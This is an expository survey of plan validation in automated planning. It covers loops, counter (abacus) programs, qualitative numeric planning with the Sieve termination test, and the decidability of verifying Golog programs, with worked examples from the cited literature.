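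For the upper bound, a validator guesses a run one step at a time, storing the current state, the belief state and a step counter. With $n$ facts, a belief state takes $2^n$ bits, one for each state, and the counter needs only slightly more, so exponential memory is enough. With 20 facts, the belief state fits in 128 kilobytes, but the run may take up to about $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ steps for each position in the program.

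## Plans with loops

Loops also occur in plans for agents that can see the whole state. How hard such a plan is to validate depends on what ends the loop, which may be a fixed count, a test on a single finite problem, or a test that must eventually succeed on problems of every size.

### Loops with a fixed count

Macros can express the instruction "repeat β 13 times", where β is a sequence of actions. Let $D_0 = \beta$ and $D_i = D_{i-1}, D_{i-1}$. In binary, 13 is 1101, or 8 + 4 + 1, so the loop becomes $D_3, D_2, D_0$. A count with $d$ binary digits needs only about $d$ definitions, and one can rewrite nested loops from the inside out. Validation therefore takes polynomial time if effects are fixed. With conditional effects it is PSPACE-complete, since the macro plan that runs a Turing machine can be written as "repeat *step* $2^k$ times".

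If effects are fixed, such a loop achieves no more than a single pass. In the notation used for macros, one pass leads from state $s$ to $s \ltimes \mathrm{eff}(\beta)$, and a second pass overwrites the same facts with the same values. A useful loop has to change something between passes, such as the object it handles. "For each box on the list, unload it" is an example, but a validator can write that loop out as a sequence of steps because the problem already lists the boxes.

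### Loops that wait for a test on a finite problem

A plan such as "repeat β until the door is open" chooses its next action from the current state. A validator can simulate such a plan on a single STRIPS problem in polynomial memory, as with reactive plans, and validation is PSPACE-complete.

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, compared looping plans with simpler ones when actions have random outcomes. They asked whether a given plan reaches the goal with a probability above a threshold. A straight plan is a fixed sequence of steps, while an acyclic plan can branch but never returns to an earlier step.

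| Plan | States described by facts | States listed one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Straight or acyclic | PP-complete | PL-complete |
| Looping | PSPACE-complete | PL-complete |

PP contains questions such as whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. PP includes NP and lies within PSPACE. PL lies within P, so loops add nothing to the difficulty if the input lists every state.

Validating a straight plan is PP-hard even if the plan has only one action. The action gives each variable of a formula a random value and evaluates the formula, so the plan succeeds with probability above one half exactly when more than half of the assignments make the formula true. To show that validating looping plans is PSPACE-hard, Littman and colleagues use a plan that repeats a single action, much like the earlier *step*, until the simulated machine accepts. This action is deterministic, so the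 hardness comes from the loop.

Their sandcastle example shows why one might still want a loop. Digging a moat succeeds with probability 0.5, and building the castle succeeds with probability 0.5 if there is a moat and 0.25 if there isn't. The plan "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 0.4375. An acyclic plan that digs up to three times, stopping once there is a moat, succeeds with probability 0.46875. A looping plan that keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability 1.

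### Generalised plans

Loops matter most when one plan has to solve many problems. Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein (2010), in *A new representation and associated algorithms for generalized planning*, give the example of taking apart towers of blocks:

- While some block has nothing on top of it and is not on the table, move it to the table.

This plan produces two actions for a tower of three blocks and 999 for a tower of 1,000. No single explicit plan works for towers of every height. *Termination and Correctness Analysis of Cyclic Control* (Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein, 2011) makes the same point about a truck that holds an unknown number of objects.

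Validating a generalised plan means deciding whether it solves every problem in a family. A related task is to compute the plan's applicability conditions, which must hold at the start for the plan to work. Running the plan tests it on one problem, but the family may have infinitely many. If quantities can also grow without limit, even a single run may go on forever without repeating a state, so the step limit that works for finite problems does not apply.

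### The transport plan as a counter program

Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein (2012), in *Applicability Conditions for Plans with Loops*, analyse a plan for moving objects from place L1 to place L2 with a truck that holds one object:

1. If no objects are left at L1, stop.
2. Load any object at L1.
3. Drive to L2 and unload.
4. Drive back to L1 and return to step 1.

Which object the truck takes makes no difference, so it is enough to count the objects in each situation. Let A be the number waiting at L1, B the number in the truck at L1, C the number in the truck at L2, and D the number delivered.

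The plan then becomes an abacus program, which has a finite number of counters, each holding a non-negative whole number, and a finite list of instructions. One kind of instruction adds 1 to a counter and goes to a given line. The other kind goes to one line if a counter is 0, and otherwise subtracts 1 from it and goes to another line.

| Line | Instruction | Part of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If A is 0, halt. Otherwise subtract 1 from A and go to 2. | test and load |
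| 2 | Add 1 to B and go to 3. | load |
| 3 | Subtract 1 from B and go to 4. | drive to L2 |
| 4 | Add 1 to C and go to 5. | drive to L2 |
| 5 | Subtract 1 from C and go to 6. | unload |
| 6 | Add 1 to D and go to 1. | unload |

Driving back empty changes none of the counters. The counter is never 0 at lines 3 and 5, because the line before each has just added 1, so neither line needs a destination for that case.

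Suppose there are $n$ objects at L1 and none elsewhere. Each pass lowers A by 1, raises D by 1 and leaves B and C at 0. After $\ell$ passes, the counters are therefore

$$A = n - \ell, \qquad B = C = 0, \qquad D = \ell.$$

After $n$ passes, A is 0, so the program halts with D equal to $n$. This holds for every $n$, including 0, so the plan always ends with every object at L2. For 1,000 objects the plan takes 4,000 actions, but the proof is the same as for three objects.

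The proof works because each pass lowers A and nothing in the loop raises it. If the truck brought one object back on each return trip, each pass would end with the same counts it started with, and the plan would run forever for every $n$ above 0.

### Why validation is undecidable in general

Abacus programs can imitate any Turing machine by storing the whole tape in two numbers. Srivastava and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Joachim Lambek and Marvin Minsky.

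Assume that the tape contains only 0s and 1s. Read the cells to the left of the head as a binary number $L$, with the cell nearest the head as the lowest digit, and read the cells to the right as a number $R$ in the same way. The current line of the program records the symbol under the head and the machine's internal state. If the machine writes the symbol $w$ and moves right, then:

- $L$ becomes $2L + w$, because the written symbol is now the nearest cell on the left.
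- The symbol under the head becomes the remainder when $R$ is divided by 2.
- $R$ becomes the quotient.

For example, if $L$ is 5 (101 in binary) and the machine writes a 1, then $L$ becomes 11 (1011 in binary). Moving left works the same way with $L$ and $R$ exchanged.

A counter program can do this arithmetic with short loops. To halve $R$, each pass of a loop subtracts 1 from $R$ twice and then adds 1 to a spare counter. The loop stops when $R$ is 0, and the remainder is 0 if that happens before the first subtraction of a pass or 1 if it happens before the second. Another loop then moves the result back to $R$. Doubling works the same way, except that each pass subtracts 1 from $R$ and adds 2 to the spare counter. Three counters are therefore enough to imitate any Turing machine whose tape uses these two symbols.

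No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts, so none can decide this for every abacus program, even from one given set of starting values. Validating plans with loops and unlimited counters is at least as hard.

One might object that real planning problems contain a fixed number of objects, so their counters are bounded. Validation is indeed decidable for each such problem, but not for the whole family. To see this, take an abacus program that starts with all counters at 0, and let the $n$-th planning problem contain a pile of $n$ tokens. The plan carries out the program with these tokens:

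- To add 1 to a counter, it moves a token from the pile to a heap for that counter.
- To subtract 1, it discards a token from the heap and another from the pile.
- When a test finds a counter at 0, it discards a token from the pile.

Each instruction uses one token from the pile. If the pile runs out before the program halts, the plan takes an action that achieves the goal; otherwise it stops without achieving it. The plan therefore ends on every problem, and is valid for every $n$ if and only if the program never halts.

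Testing this plan on the problems in order of size would eventually reveal any mistake in it, but no finite number of successes would prove it valid. The planner Kplanner, which Hector Levesque described in 2005, guarantees its looping plans only for a range of sizes that the user chooses.

### Simple loops

Many plans with loops are still easy to analyse. A simple loop is a cycle with only one path around it, although the plan may leave it at several points. The transport plan and the halving loop are examples.

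Srivastava and colleagues prove that, for an abacus program in which every loop is simple, one can compute the starting values that lead to given counter values at a given line. The result is a list of alternatives, each a set of linear equations and inequalities. The program reaches that line with those counter values if and only if its starting values satisfy at least one alternative.

The method relies on every complete pass having the same effect on the counters. Suppose that a counter starts at $r$, that a complete pass changes it by $\Delta$, and that by the time a certain test occurs, the current pass has changed it by $d$. In pass $j$, the test sees the value

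$$r + (j-1)\Delta + d.$$

Execution stays in the loop only if this value is positive, or in some cases 0. The value changes by the same amount in each pass, so if it is positive in the first and last passes, it is positive in every pass between them. Likewise, if it is 0 in the first and last passes, it is 0 in every pass between them. A validator therefore only has to check the first and last passes, treating the number of passes $\ell$ as an unknown.

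The halving loop can also describe a truck that must carry boxes in pairs. A is now the number of boxes left, and the plan should end at the first test, with no box left over. Each pass lowers A by 2. In terms of the starting value of A, the first pass requires $A \ge 2$, the last requires $A - 2(\ell-1) \ge 2$, and leaving at the first test after $\ell$ passes requires $A - 2\ell = 0$. Since the plan also works when A starts at 0, it works if and only if the number of boxes is even. With seven boxes, the truck makes three trips and the plan gets stuck with one box left.

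For one simple loop with $m$ actions, computing the conditions takes time proportional to $m$. A program with several loops may have many paths between them, and the method computes separate conditions for each path. In the worst case, the combined list of conditions grows exponentially with the size of the program.

In a larger example, servers start at one place and monitors at another. One truck takes servers one at a time to a junction, where a second truck picks up each server along with a monitor and delivers the pair. The computed condition, which is not stated anywhere in the text of the plan, is that the numbers of servers and monitors must be equal.

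### Nested loops

Srivastava and colleagues extend the method to loops with shortcuts. Every cycle in such a loop passes through the same point, which we can call the hub. The plan can follow several routes from the hub, but all of them lead back to it. Many nested loops in ordinary programs have this form.

The extension also requires the loop to be monotone, which means that if a complete trip along one route raises a counter overall, no complete trip along another route may lower it overall. A counter may still go up and down within a trip.

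If the program makes no arbitrary choices, the following algorithm computes the result for given starting values:

1. Find the route whose tests the current counter values satisfy. There is at most one, because the branches of each test exclude each other. If there is none, stop.
2. Compute how many trips in a row the program can make along this route. If there is no limit, report that the loop never ends.
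3. Update the counters for all of these trips at once, remove the route from the list, and return to step 1.

Removing the route is safe because the loop is monotone. For example, once a falling counter is too low for a route, no other route can raise it. With $N$ routes and at most $b$ tests on each, the algorithm takes time proportional to $N^2 b$. This time does not depend on the counters' values, whereas running the plan would take longer for larger values. However, $N$ can be exponential in the number of shortcuts.

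A plan may also branch on something that the counters do not determine, such as what a sensor reports. The method then uses one unknown for the number of trips along each route and computes how low each counter could fall. Srivastava and colleagues give an example with two routes. The first lowers a counter by 5 and then raises it by 1, and the second lowers it by 3 and then raises it by 2. If the program makes three trips along the first route and two along the second, the counter falls by 14 in total, but it must start at 16 or more to stay non-negative in every order of trips. If it starts at 15, the program succeeds when the trips along the second route come first but fails when they come last.

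The computed conditions always guarantee that the plan reaches the target. They are also necessary if the order of the trips does not affect which values are reachable. When the order matters, they may exclude some starting values from which a lucky order would succeed. Excluding these values is reasonable for an agent that cannot choose the order.

One application is a version of the servers-and-monitors problem in which servers may disappear at the junction and heavy servers need a forklift. The plan has eight routes, four of which use up an extra server. The conditions require as many servers as monitors, plus one for each loss, so with ten monitors and three losses the plan needs 13 servers. In another plan, a robot empties recycling bins and has to inspect each object to tell whether it is paper or glass. Its conditions require each container to have enough room for its kind of material.

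The program computed conditions for ten plans, most of them from earlier papers. The plan with lost and heavy servers took the longest, 0.06 seconds on a 2.5 GHz dual-core computer, and the others took at most 0.02 seconds. The program found that one navigation plan works only on square grids. It also proved that a plan from Kplanner works for every size, while Kplanner had guaranteed it only for a range of sizes. The method is fast on plans this small, but ten examples are little evidence of how often larger plans have a suitable structure. The program reports failure when a plan lacks such a structure.

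These results depend on monotonicity. Srivastava and colleagues show that without it, a single loop with shortcuts can simulate any abacus program. They add one counter for each line of the original program, which is 1 when it is that line's turn and 0 otherwise. On each trip, the new program finds the counter that is 1, sets it to 0, carries out that line's instruction and sets the next line's counter to 1. Some routes therefore raise a counter that others lower, and validation becomes undecidable.

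*Hierarchical Decompositions and Termination Analysis for Generalized Planning* (Srivastava, 2022) cites a result by Yuxiao Hu and Hector Levesque that termination is decidable for plans that iterate over a single numerical parameter. The paper also gives a test for plans that can have any loop structure but must change counters by exact amounts. The test breaks a plan into a hierarchy of simpler plans and combines arguments that each of them terminates. Every plan that passes the test does terminate, but the test misses some terminating plans.

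### Qualitative numeric planning

Validation also becomes decidable if plans cannot count exactly. In qualitative numeric planning, an action can increase or decrease a quantity by an unknown amount, and a plan can only test whether the quantity is 0. Each decrease is at least some fixed positive amount, which may be unknown, unless a smaller decrease is enough to reach 0. So a quantity that keeps decreasing without ever increasing eventually reaches 0.

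This can be more realistic than exact counting. *Tractability of Planning with Loops* (Srivastava, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot that picks up clothes from a heap and washes them. The robot cannot tell exactly how many clothes are in the heap or how many it will grasp at a time, but each successful grasp makes the heap smaller. The paper's system found a plan in less than a second, and the robot carried it out.

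Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Qualitative Numerical Planning*, give a small example with two quantities, X and Y. Both are positive at the start, and the goal is that X is 0. The policy has two rules:

- If X and Y are positive, lower Y.
- If X is positive and Y is 0, lower X and raise Y.

This acts as a nested loop. The inner loop brings Y to 0, and each step of the outer loop lowers X and makes Y positive again. No one can say in advance how many steps this will take, because each increase in Y can be arbitrarily large. One rule raises Y and the other lowers it, so the loop is not monotone and the earlier method for exact counters does not apply.

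The standard termination test is called Sieve. It begins with a graph that has one node for each reachable combination of facts and of quantities being zero or positive, and an arrow for each possible step under the policy. It then repeats these steps:

1. Divide the graph into its strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another.
2. Find a component in which some quantity falls but never rises.
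3. Remove all arrows in this component that lower the quantity.

If no cycles remain at the end, the policy terminates. If cycles remain but there is no suitable quantity, it may run forever.

In the example, the two nodes with X positive form a component. X only falls there, so Sieve removes the arrow that lowers X while leaving it positive. That arrow also raised Y, so once it is gone, Y only falls too. Sieve then removes the arrows that lower Y. No cycle remains, so the policy terminates.

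Sieve never wrongly reports termination, because no run can lower a quantity infinitely often if it raises it only finitely often. Conversely, if a cycle remains, each quantity that falls somewhere in the component also rises somewhere in it. One can then choose the amounts so that the increases always make up for the decreases, which gives a run that never ends. The test is therefore exact for qualitative changes.

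Bonet and Geffner prove that a policy solves a qualitative problem if and only if it terminates and the goal remains reachable from every state the policy can lead to, so termination alone is not enough. *Tractability of Planning with Loops* gives an example in which an agent needs both ore and coal to make iron. One policy sells the agent's coal when it has no ore and sells its ore when it has no coal. The goal always remains reachable, because a mining action might produce enough of both, but the agent could mine and sell forever. A better policy, which terminates, mines whichever material is missing.

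If quantities change by exactly 1, a positive answer from the test is still correct, but a negative answer may not be. Srivastava and colleagues extend the test to plans that can compare quantities with fixed thresholds, and give an example in which the plan stays in a cycle only while $x$ is between 1 and 5. Each pass raises $x$ twice and lowers it once. If every change is exactly 1, $x$ gains 1 per pass, so the plan soon leaves the cycle. If the amounts are unknown, the decrease could cancel both increases, so the test cannot confirm that the plan terminates. Srivastava and colleagues also show that plans of this form can simulate abacus programs when the changes are exact, so no test can correctly decide whether every such plan terminates.

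Sieve takes time polynomial in the size of the graph, but $n$ facts and quantities can give $2^n$ nodes. The test is still polynomial in the size of the input if the policy is a table with a row for each node it can reach, but if the policy is a short list of rules, the graph may be exponentially larger than the rules. Validation is then PSPACE-hard, because a qualitative problem without quantities is an ordinary STRIPS problem and the rules are a reactive plan.

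Finding a policy for a qualitative problem is also decidable, whereas plan existence with exact numerical variables is undecidable in general. Bonet and Geffner show that deciding whether a qualitative problem has a solution is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The previous upper bound was EXPSPACE.

### From planning problems to quantities

A proof about a qualitative problem applies to real planning problems only if its quantities describe those problems correctly. Suppose the goal is to clear block A, and let $n$ be the number of blocks above it. One rule picks up a block from above A, which lowers $n$, and the other puts the block down somewhere that leaves $n$ unchanged. These rules terminate for every number of blocks. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) points out that if the second rule allowed $n$ to change, the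 robot could pick up the same block and put it back above A forever.

Several recent papers try to find suitable quantities automatically. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (2025) translates certain planning domains into qualitative problems while preserving their solutions. *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to propose the translation. Sieve can check a policy for the translated problem, but it cannot detect errors in the translation.

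In their 2025 paper, Bonet and Geffner learn both the quantities and the rules from example plans. They replace Sieve with a faster test that recognises slightly fewer terminating policies. The test arranges the quantities in layers. Quantities in the first layer can change only finitely often, however the others change, and quantities in each later layer can change only finitely often once the earlier layers have stopped changing. In the nested-loop example, X belongs to the first layer because no rule raises it, and Y belongs to the second because it rises only when X falls. With this test built in, the learning procedure could choose from hundreds of thousands of candidate quantities, compared with a few hundred at most for earlier methods of this kind.

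The layers guarantee termination on every problem in the family, because the argument depends only on the rules. A valid policy must also have an applicable action in every unsolved state it reaches, and must never reach a state from which the goal is unreachable. The termination test proves neither condition, so even if the policy solves the training problems, both conditions must still be proved for the rest of the family.

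## Plans written in the programming language Golog

A plan can also be a program in which the author fixes some steps and leaves other decisions open. The best-known language for such plans is Golog, which Levesque, Reiter and colleagues (1997) introduced in *Golog*. The name stands for "AlGOl in LOGic" (Lespérance, 2024, *Golog & ConGolog*). Finding a plan from scratch takes too much computation in all but simple settings (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque, 2000), so a Golog programmer supplies the outline and an interpreter fills in the rest.

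Golog programs use first-order logic to describe the world, so there may be infinitely many objects, and the starting state may be only partly known. Both possibilities make validation harder than in STRIPS.

### The situation calculus

Golog is based on the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is the history of all actions taken so far. The initial situation $S_0$ is the empty history, and $do(a,s)$ is the situation that results from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. A fluent is a property that actions can change, such as $OnRobot(x)$, which means that the robot is carrying dish $x$.

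Each fluent $F$ has a successor state axiom, which states exactly when $F$ holds after an action:

$$F(x) \text{ after } a \iff \gamma^+_F(x,a) \ \lor\ \big(F(x) \land \neg\gamma^-_F(x,a)\big).$$

Here $\gamma^+_F$ is the condition under which $a$ makes $F(x)$ true, and $\gamma^-_F$ is the condition under which $a$ makes it false. Everything on the right refers to the situation before the action. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs*, Claßen, Liebenberg and colleagues (2014) use a robot that collects dirty dishes. One of its axioms is

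$$OnRobot(x) \text{ after } a \iff \exists y\ a = load(x,y) \ \lor\ \big(OnRobot(x) \land a \neq unload(x)\big).$$

This has the same form as the STRIPS rule for computing the next state, except that $x$ ranges over all objects. The description of $S_0$ is also more flexible than in STRIPS. It is a list of sentences that can state that some dish in room 1 is dirty without identifying the dish.

A validator can use these axioms to work backwards from the goal, a method known as regression. For example, the robot is carrying nothing after $unload(d_2)$ exactly if it was carrying nothing except possibly $d_2$ beforehand, so the validator can replace the first condition with the second. Repeating this for every action in an explicit plan turns the goal into a sentence about $S_0$, and each action's precondition can be turned into a sentence about $S_0$ in the same way. The plan is valid exactly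 if all these sentences follow from the description of $S_0$. In unrestricted first-order logic, no algorithm can always decide whether one sentence follows from others, so validating even an explicit plan is undecidable.

### A Golog program and its executions

Golog has the following constructs, where δ stands for any program:

| Construct | Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Action | $a$ | take action $a$ |
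| Test | $\varphi?$ | continue only if $\varphi$ holds now |
| Sequence | $\delta_1; \delta_2$ | run $\delta_1$, then $\delta_2$ |
| Choice between programs | $\delta_1 \mid \delta_2$ | run either one |
| Choice of an argument | $\pi x.\,\delta$ | pick any object $x$ and run $\delta$ with it |
| Iteration | $\delta^*$ | run $\delta$ any number of times, or not at all |
| Procedure | a name for $\delta$ | run $\delta$ wherever the name occurs |

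Unlike a macro, a procedure can have arguments and call itself. For example, a procedure for clearing a block can call itself to clear the block on top of it and then move that block to the table.

Conditionals and loops in Golog are abbreviations. "While φ do δ" stands for $(\varphi?;\delta)^*;\neg\varphi?$. The iteration could stop at any point, but the final test rules out stopping while φ still holds.

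The following program is one round of the dish robot's work, with the unloading moved to the end:

1. Choose a room $y$ and go there.
2. While there is a dirty dish in $y$, choose a dish $x$ and load it.
3. Go to the kitchen.
4. While the robot is carrying a dish, choose a dish $x$ and unload it.

In Golog, the first two lines are

$$\pi y.\big(goToRoom(y);\ \textbf{while } \exists x\, DirtyDish(x,y)\ \textbf{do}\ \pi x.\,load(x,y)\big).$$

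The robot can load only dirty dishes in its current room, and unload only dishes it is carrying. Suppose it starts in the kitchen with nothing on it, dishes $d_1$ and $d_2$ are dirty in room $r_1$, and the only other room, $r_2$, has no dirty dishes. The goal is that no room contains a dirty dish and the robot is carrying none. One execution is:

| Step | Tests and choices | Action | Dirty in $r_1$ | On the robot |
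|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | choose $y = r_1$ | $goToRoom(r_1)$ | $d_1, d_2$ | none |
| 2 | dirty dish in $r_1$; choose $d_1$ | $load(d_1,r_1)$ | $d_2$ | $d_1$ |
| 3 | dirty dish in $r_1$; choose $d_2$ | $load(d_2,r_1)$ | none | $d_1, d_2$ |
| 4 | no dirty dish in $r_1$ | $goToKitchen$ | none | $d_1, d_2$ |
| 5 | dish on robot; choose $d_1$ | $unload(d_1)$ | none | $d_2$ |
| 6 | dish on robot; choose $d_2$ | $unload(d_2)$ | none | none |

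The program has five executions. In four of them, the robot goes to $r_1$, and these differ only in the order of loading and unloading. In the fifth, the robot goes to $r_2$, finds nothing and returns to the kitchen, so this execution does not achieve the goal.

### What it means for a program to be valid

Whether the dish program is valid depends on who makes the choices. If an interpreter makes them in the robot's favour, one successful execution is enough. Golog interpreters normally work this way, reasoning about preconditions and effects to find a legal execution that terminates, as De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues describe in *IndiGolog*. If nobody controls the choices, every execution has to succeed, and the dish program is invalid because of $r_2$. Adding the test "there is a dirty dish in $y$" right after the choice of $y$ makes it valid in this stricter sense too.

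*A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) gives the standard notation: $Do(\delta,s,s')$ means that an execution of δ that starts in $s$ can legally end in $s'$. The two conditions are then

$$\exists s\,\big(Do(\delta,S_0,s) \land Goal(s)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \forall s\,\big(Do(\delta,S_0,s) \rightarrow Goal(s)\big).$$

In each case, the formula must follow from the axioms. Under the second condition, every run must also end without getting stuck. Without this requirement, a program consisting of an impossible test would count as valid because it has no executions.

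For a single STRIPS problem and a program without procedures, deciding whether some execution reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether every execution does. The first question is PSPACE-hard because it includes plan existence. With actions $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the program $(a_1 \mid \dots \mid a_m)^*; Goal?$ has an execution exactly if the problem has a plan. The second is PSPACE-hard because a while-loop can express the reactive rule "take the possible action with the lowest number". Polynomial memory is enough for both questions, as it is for reactive plans.

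If the description of the starting state is incomplete, a robot may be unable to carry out a program even when the axioms imply that a successful execution exists. Suppose one dish is dirty, but the robot does not know whether it is in $r_1$ or $r_2$. With the added test, the program has a successful execution in either case, so the first formula follows from the axioms, but the robot does not know which room to choose. A program that such a robot can carry out has to test what the robot knows, as knowledge-based programs do.

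Many robot programs are also meant to run forever. In the original example, the dish robot repeats its rounds while people keep reporting new dirty dishes, so there is no final state in which to check a goal. Claßen and colleagues instead ask whether the robot will eventually serve every request, or whether it could run forever without serving any. Temporal logic expresses such properties with operators for "eventually", "always", "on some run" and "on every run". It can also express that every run of a program eventually terminates in a goal state, using an extra fluent that becomes true on termination.

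Claßen and colleagues' algorithm checks whether a dish $x$ in room $y$ can stay dirty forever. It first attaches the condition "$x$ is dirty in $y$" to each point in the program. It then uses regression to compute when the program can take one more step and still satisfy the condition at the next point, adds this requirement, and repeats until nothing changes. In this example, the first round adds nothing, because someone can always report another dish while $x$ stays where it is. The dish can therefore stay dirty forever if and only if it is dirty at the start. This could happen if the robot never chooses room $y$.

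In general, the algorithm may never finish, either because it has to check whether two first-order conditions are equivalent, which is undecidable, or because the conditions keep changing forever.

### Three sources of undecidability

Claßen and colleagues show that verification becomes decidable under three restrictions, and that dropping any one of them makes it undecidable again.

**The logic.** Even the program $\varphi?$, a single test, is hard to validate: it can run exactly if φ holds at the start, so one has to decide whether φ follows from the description of $S_0$. The first restriction therefore allows only two variables in each formula, which makes this question decidable. A formula can reuse its variables, so two are enough to state that there is a path of three steps along a relation $R$:

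$$\exists x \exists y\,\big(R(x,y) \land \exists x\,(R(y,x) \land \exists y\, R(x,y))\big).$$

Two variables are not enough to state that $R$ is transitive.

A Golog program that chooses arguments inside a loop can simulate a Turing machine, with objects representing the tape cells. On each pass, the program chooses the current cell $x$ and a neighbouring cell $y$, then takes an action that writes on $x$ and moves the head to $y$. When the head moves past the rightmost cell visited so far, a test requires $y$ to be a cell it has never visited. Although the program is finite and each action changes only properties of the cells it names, the program can use an unlimited number of cells. The second restriction prevents this by requiring each choice to come from a finite list, such as $\{d_1, d_2\}$. The program then contains finitely many ground actions, which are actions with specific objects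 filled in.

**Effects on objects that the action does not name.** If the program can't choose new cells, the successor state axioms can do it instead. In *Decidable Verification of Golog Programs over Non-Local Effect Actions*, Zarrieß and Claßen (2016) show this with a machine that has two counters. Three short sentences about a relation $Adj$ create an infinite chain of objects that begins at an object named 0. The fluent $C_0$ is true of exactly one object, and that object's distance from 0 is the value of the first counter. The action $Inc_0$ has no arguments, and its effect is

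$$C_0(x) \text{ after } Inc_0 \iff \exists y\,\big(C_0(y) \land Adj(y,x)\big).$$

$Dec_0$ moves the marker back by one object, and the second counter works the same way. One program with these actions is

$$Inc_0;\ Inc_0;\ Inc_0;\ \textbf{while } \neg C_0(0)\ \textbf{do}\ (Dec_0;\ Inc_1;\ Inc_1).$$

The program raises the first counter to 3, then adds 2 to the second counter each time it lowers the first by 1, so the second counter ends at 6. This program is easy to analyse, but programs of this kind can simulate any two-counter machine, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts.

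Each of these actions changes only two facts, so even actions that affect few objects can cause undecidability. The third restriction of Claßen and colleagues rules out such actions by requiring effects to be local or context-free. An action has local effects if it changes only properties of objects it names. Locking a door has local effects, but exploding a bomb doesn't, because it destroys everything nearby. Effects are context-free if their conditions involve only properties that never change. For example, a dropped object breaks if it is fragile, and being fragile is permanent. The effects of STRIPS actions are both local and context-free.

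The decidable fragments also leave out procedures. If two programs can run concurrently, as in the extended language ConGolog, recursive procedures lead to undecidability even with finitely many facts. A chain of unfinished calls can store a list of symbols, one per call. Two recursive procedures running concurrently can therefore store the parts of a Turing machine's tape to the left and right of the head.

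### Local effects

Zarrieß and Claßen extended the decidability result in two 2014 papers, *On the Decidability of Verifying LTL Properties of GOLOG Programs* and *Verifying CTL∗ Properties of GOLOG Programs over Local-Effect Actions*. They used the logic C2, which adds counting to two-variable logic and can express, for example, that at most one server hosts each process. Their results require ground actions and local effects, and cover a wide range of temporal properties.

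Under these restrictions, only finitely many facts can change, although there may be infinitely many objects. If $k$ facts can change, a history of any length has one of at most $3^k$ combined effects, because it makes each of these facts true, makes it false or leaves it unchanged.

However, the program's tests may refer to objects that it never names. In an example from both papers, block $b$ is on a table, and the program removes it. Afterwards, the sentence "something is on the table" is false if $b$ was the only object there, and true otherwise. Zarrieß and Claßen therefore sort starting states into types. A type specifies, for each relevant sentence and each combined effect, whether the sentence would be true after that effect. The program behaves the same way in all starting states of a given type, and there are finitely many types, so the infinite problem reduces to a finite one.

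To determine whether a type can occur, the algorithm writes a sentence for each combined effect and checks whether all these sentences together are consistent with the description of $S_0$. With 20 changeable facts, there are up to $3^{20}$ combined effects, or about 3.5 billion. The list of sentences is exponentially long, and checking consistency in C2 can take exponential time in the length of the list, even for an algorithm that can guess. The upper bound is therefore 2-NEXPTIME, the class of problems that such an algorithm can solve in doubly exponential time, such as $2^{2^n}$. This bound is for deciding whether the program has the desired property from at least one starting state that the description allows. Zarrieß and Claßen leave the exact complexity open.

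The dish program above is outside this fragment because it can choose any dish or room. Making it choose from finite lists of dishes and rooms brings it into the fragment.

### Acyclic and bounded theories

Requiring local effects excludes some ordinary actions, such as moving a briefcase, which also moves contents that the action does not name. Zarrieß and Claßen's 2016 paper allows such effects as long as the fluents do not depend on each other in a cycle. To check for cycles, one draws an arrow from fluent F to fluent G if G helps to determine which objects an action changes F for. Conditions that determine only whether the action has any effect do not count. In the briefcase example, an arrow goes from "at" to "in", but no arrow goes from "in" to "at".

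Their main example has two servers and a virtual machine that runs an unknown number of processes. The program repeats the following:

1. If the virtual machine's server is overloaded, move the virtual machine to the other server.

Meanwhile, attacks can overload either server, and repairs can restore it. If the other server is not overloaded, moving the virtual machine there makes all the machine's processes available, however many there are. Which processes become available depends on what the virtual machine runs, but no action changes that, so the dependencies form no cycle. An algorithm can therefore decide, for example, whether all the processes can be available infinitely often even if both servers are overloaded infinitely often.

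The counter program fails the test because the new position of $C_0$ depends on its old position. In an acyclic theory, fluents with no outgoing arrows can change in only finitely many ways, so the fluents that depend directly on them can too, and so on up the graph. Zarrieß and Claßen prove a similar result for "flat" theories, which may have cycles but cannot use quantifiers such as "there is" to determine which objects change.

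In 2012, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi showed that verification is decidable if there is a fixed limit on how many facts can hold in any one situation. A robot with at most ten open requests at a time could satisfy this condition even if it eventually handles infinitely many different dishes. The particular dishes don't matter, only which facts are about the same dish, and at most ten facts can form only finitely many such patterns. The counter program doesn't satisfy the condition, because its chain consists of infinitely many facts.

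Zarrieß and Claßen point out that it is undecidable in general whether a theory is bounded. One can tell from the text of the axioms whether effects are local and whether a theory is acyclic or flat, but these fragments require ground actions.

*Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) cites a result by Liu on belief programs, which are similar to knowledge-based programs but use degrees of belief. Verifying the probabilistic temporal properties of belief programs is still undecidable when all effects are context-free, though Liu also identified a decidable fragment.

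### Translating programs into planning problems

If there are finitely many objects and the starting state is fully known, an ordinary planner can search for a successful execution of the program. *Exploiting Procedural Domain Control Knowledge in State-of-the-Art Planners* (Baier, Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) shows how to do this for programs that use any of the constructs in the table above except procedures.

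The translation adds a fluent that records the current position in the program. For example, the program "while φ do (if ψ then a else b); c" has nine positions. Action a is possible only at position 3 and moves the program to position 4. Extra actions carry out the tests and jumps. At position 2, one of these leads to position 3 if ψ is true, and another leads to position 5, where b is possible, if ψ is false. Further facts record the object chosen for each variable. The goal also requires the program to have reached its last position.

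Baier and colleagues prove that removing the extra actions from a plan for the new problem leaves a plan for the original problem that is also an execution of the program, and that every such execution can be found this way. The translation lengthens the problem by at most a constant multiple of $km$, where $m$ is the size of the program and $k$ is the nesting depth of its argument choices.

They tested this on 30 problems from each of three planning competition domains. The table shows how many problems their planner solved:

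| Domain | Without a program | With a program, best heuristic | With a program, blind search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 9 | 15 | 3 |
| Rovers | 10 | 28 | 30 |
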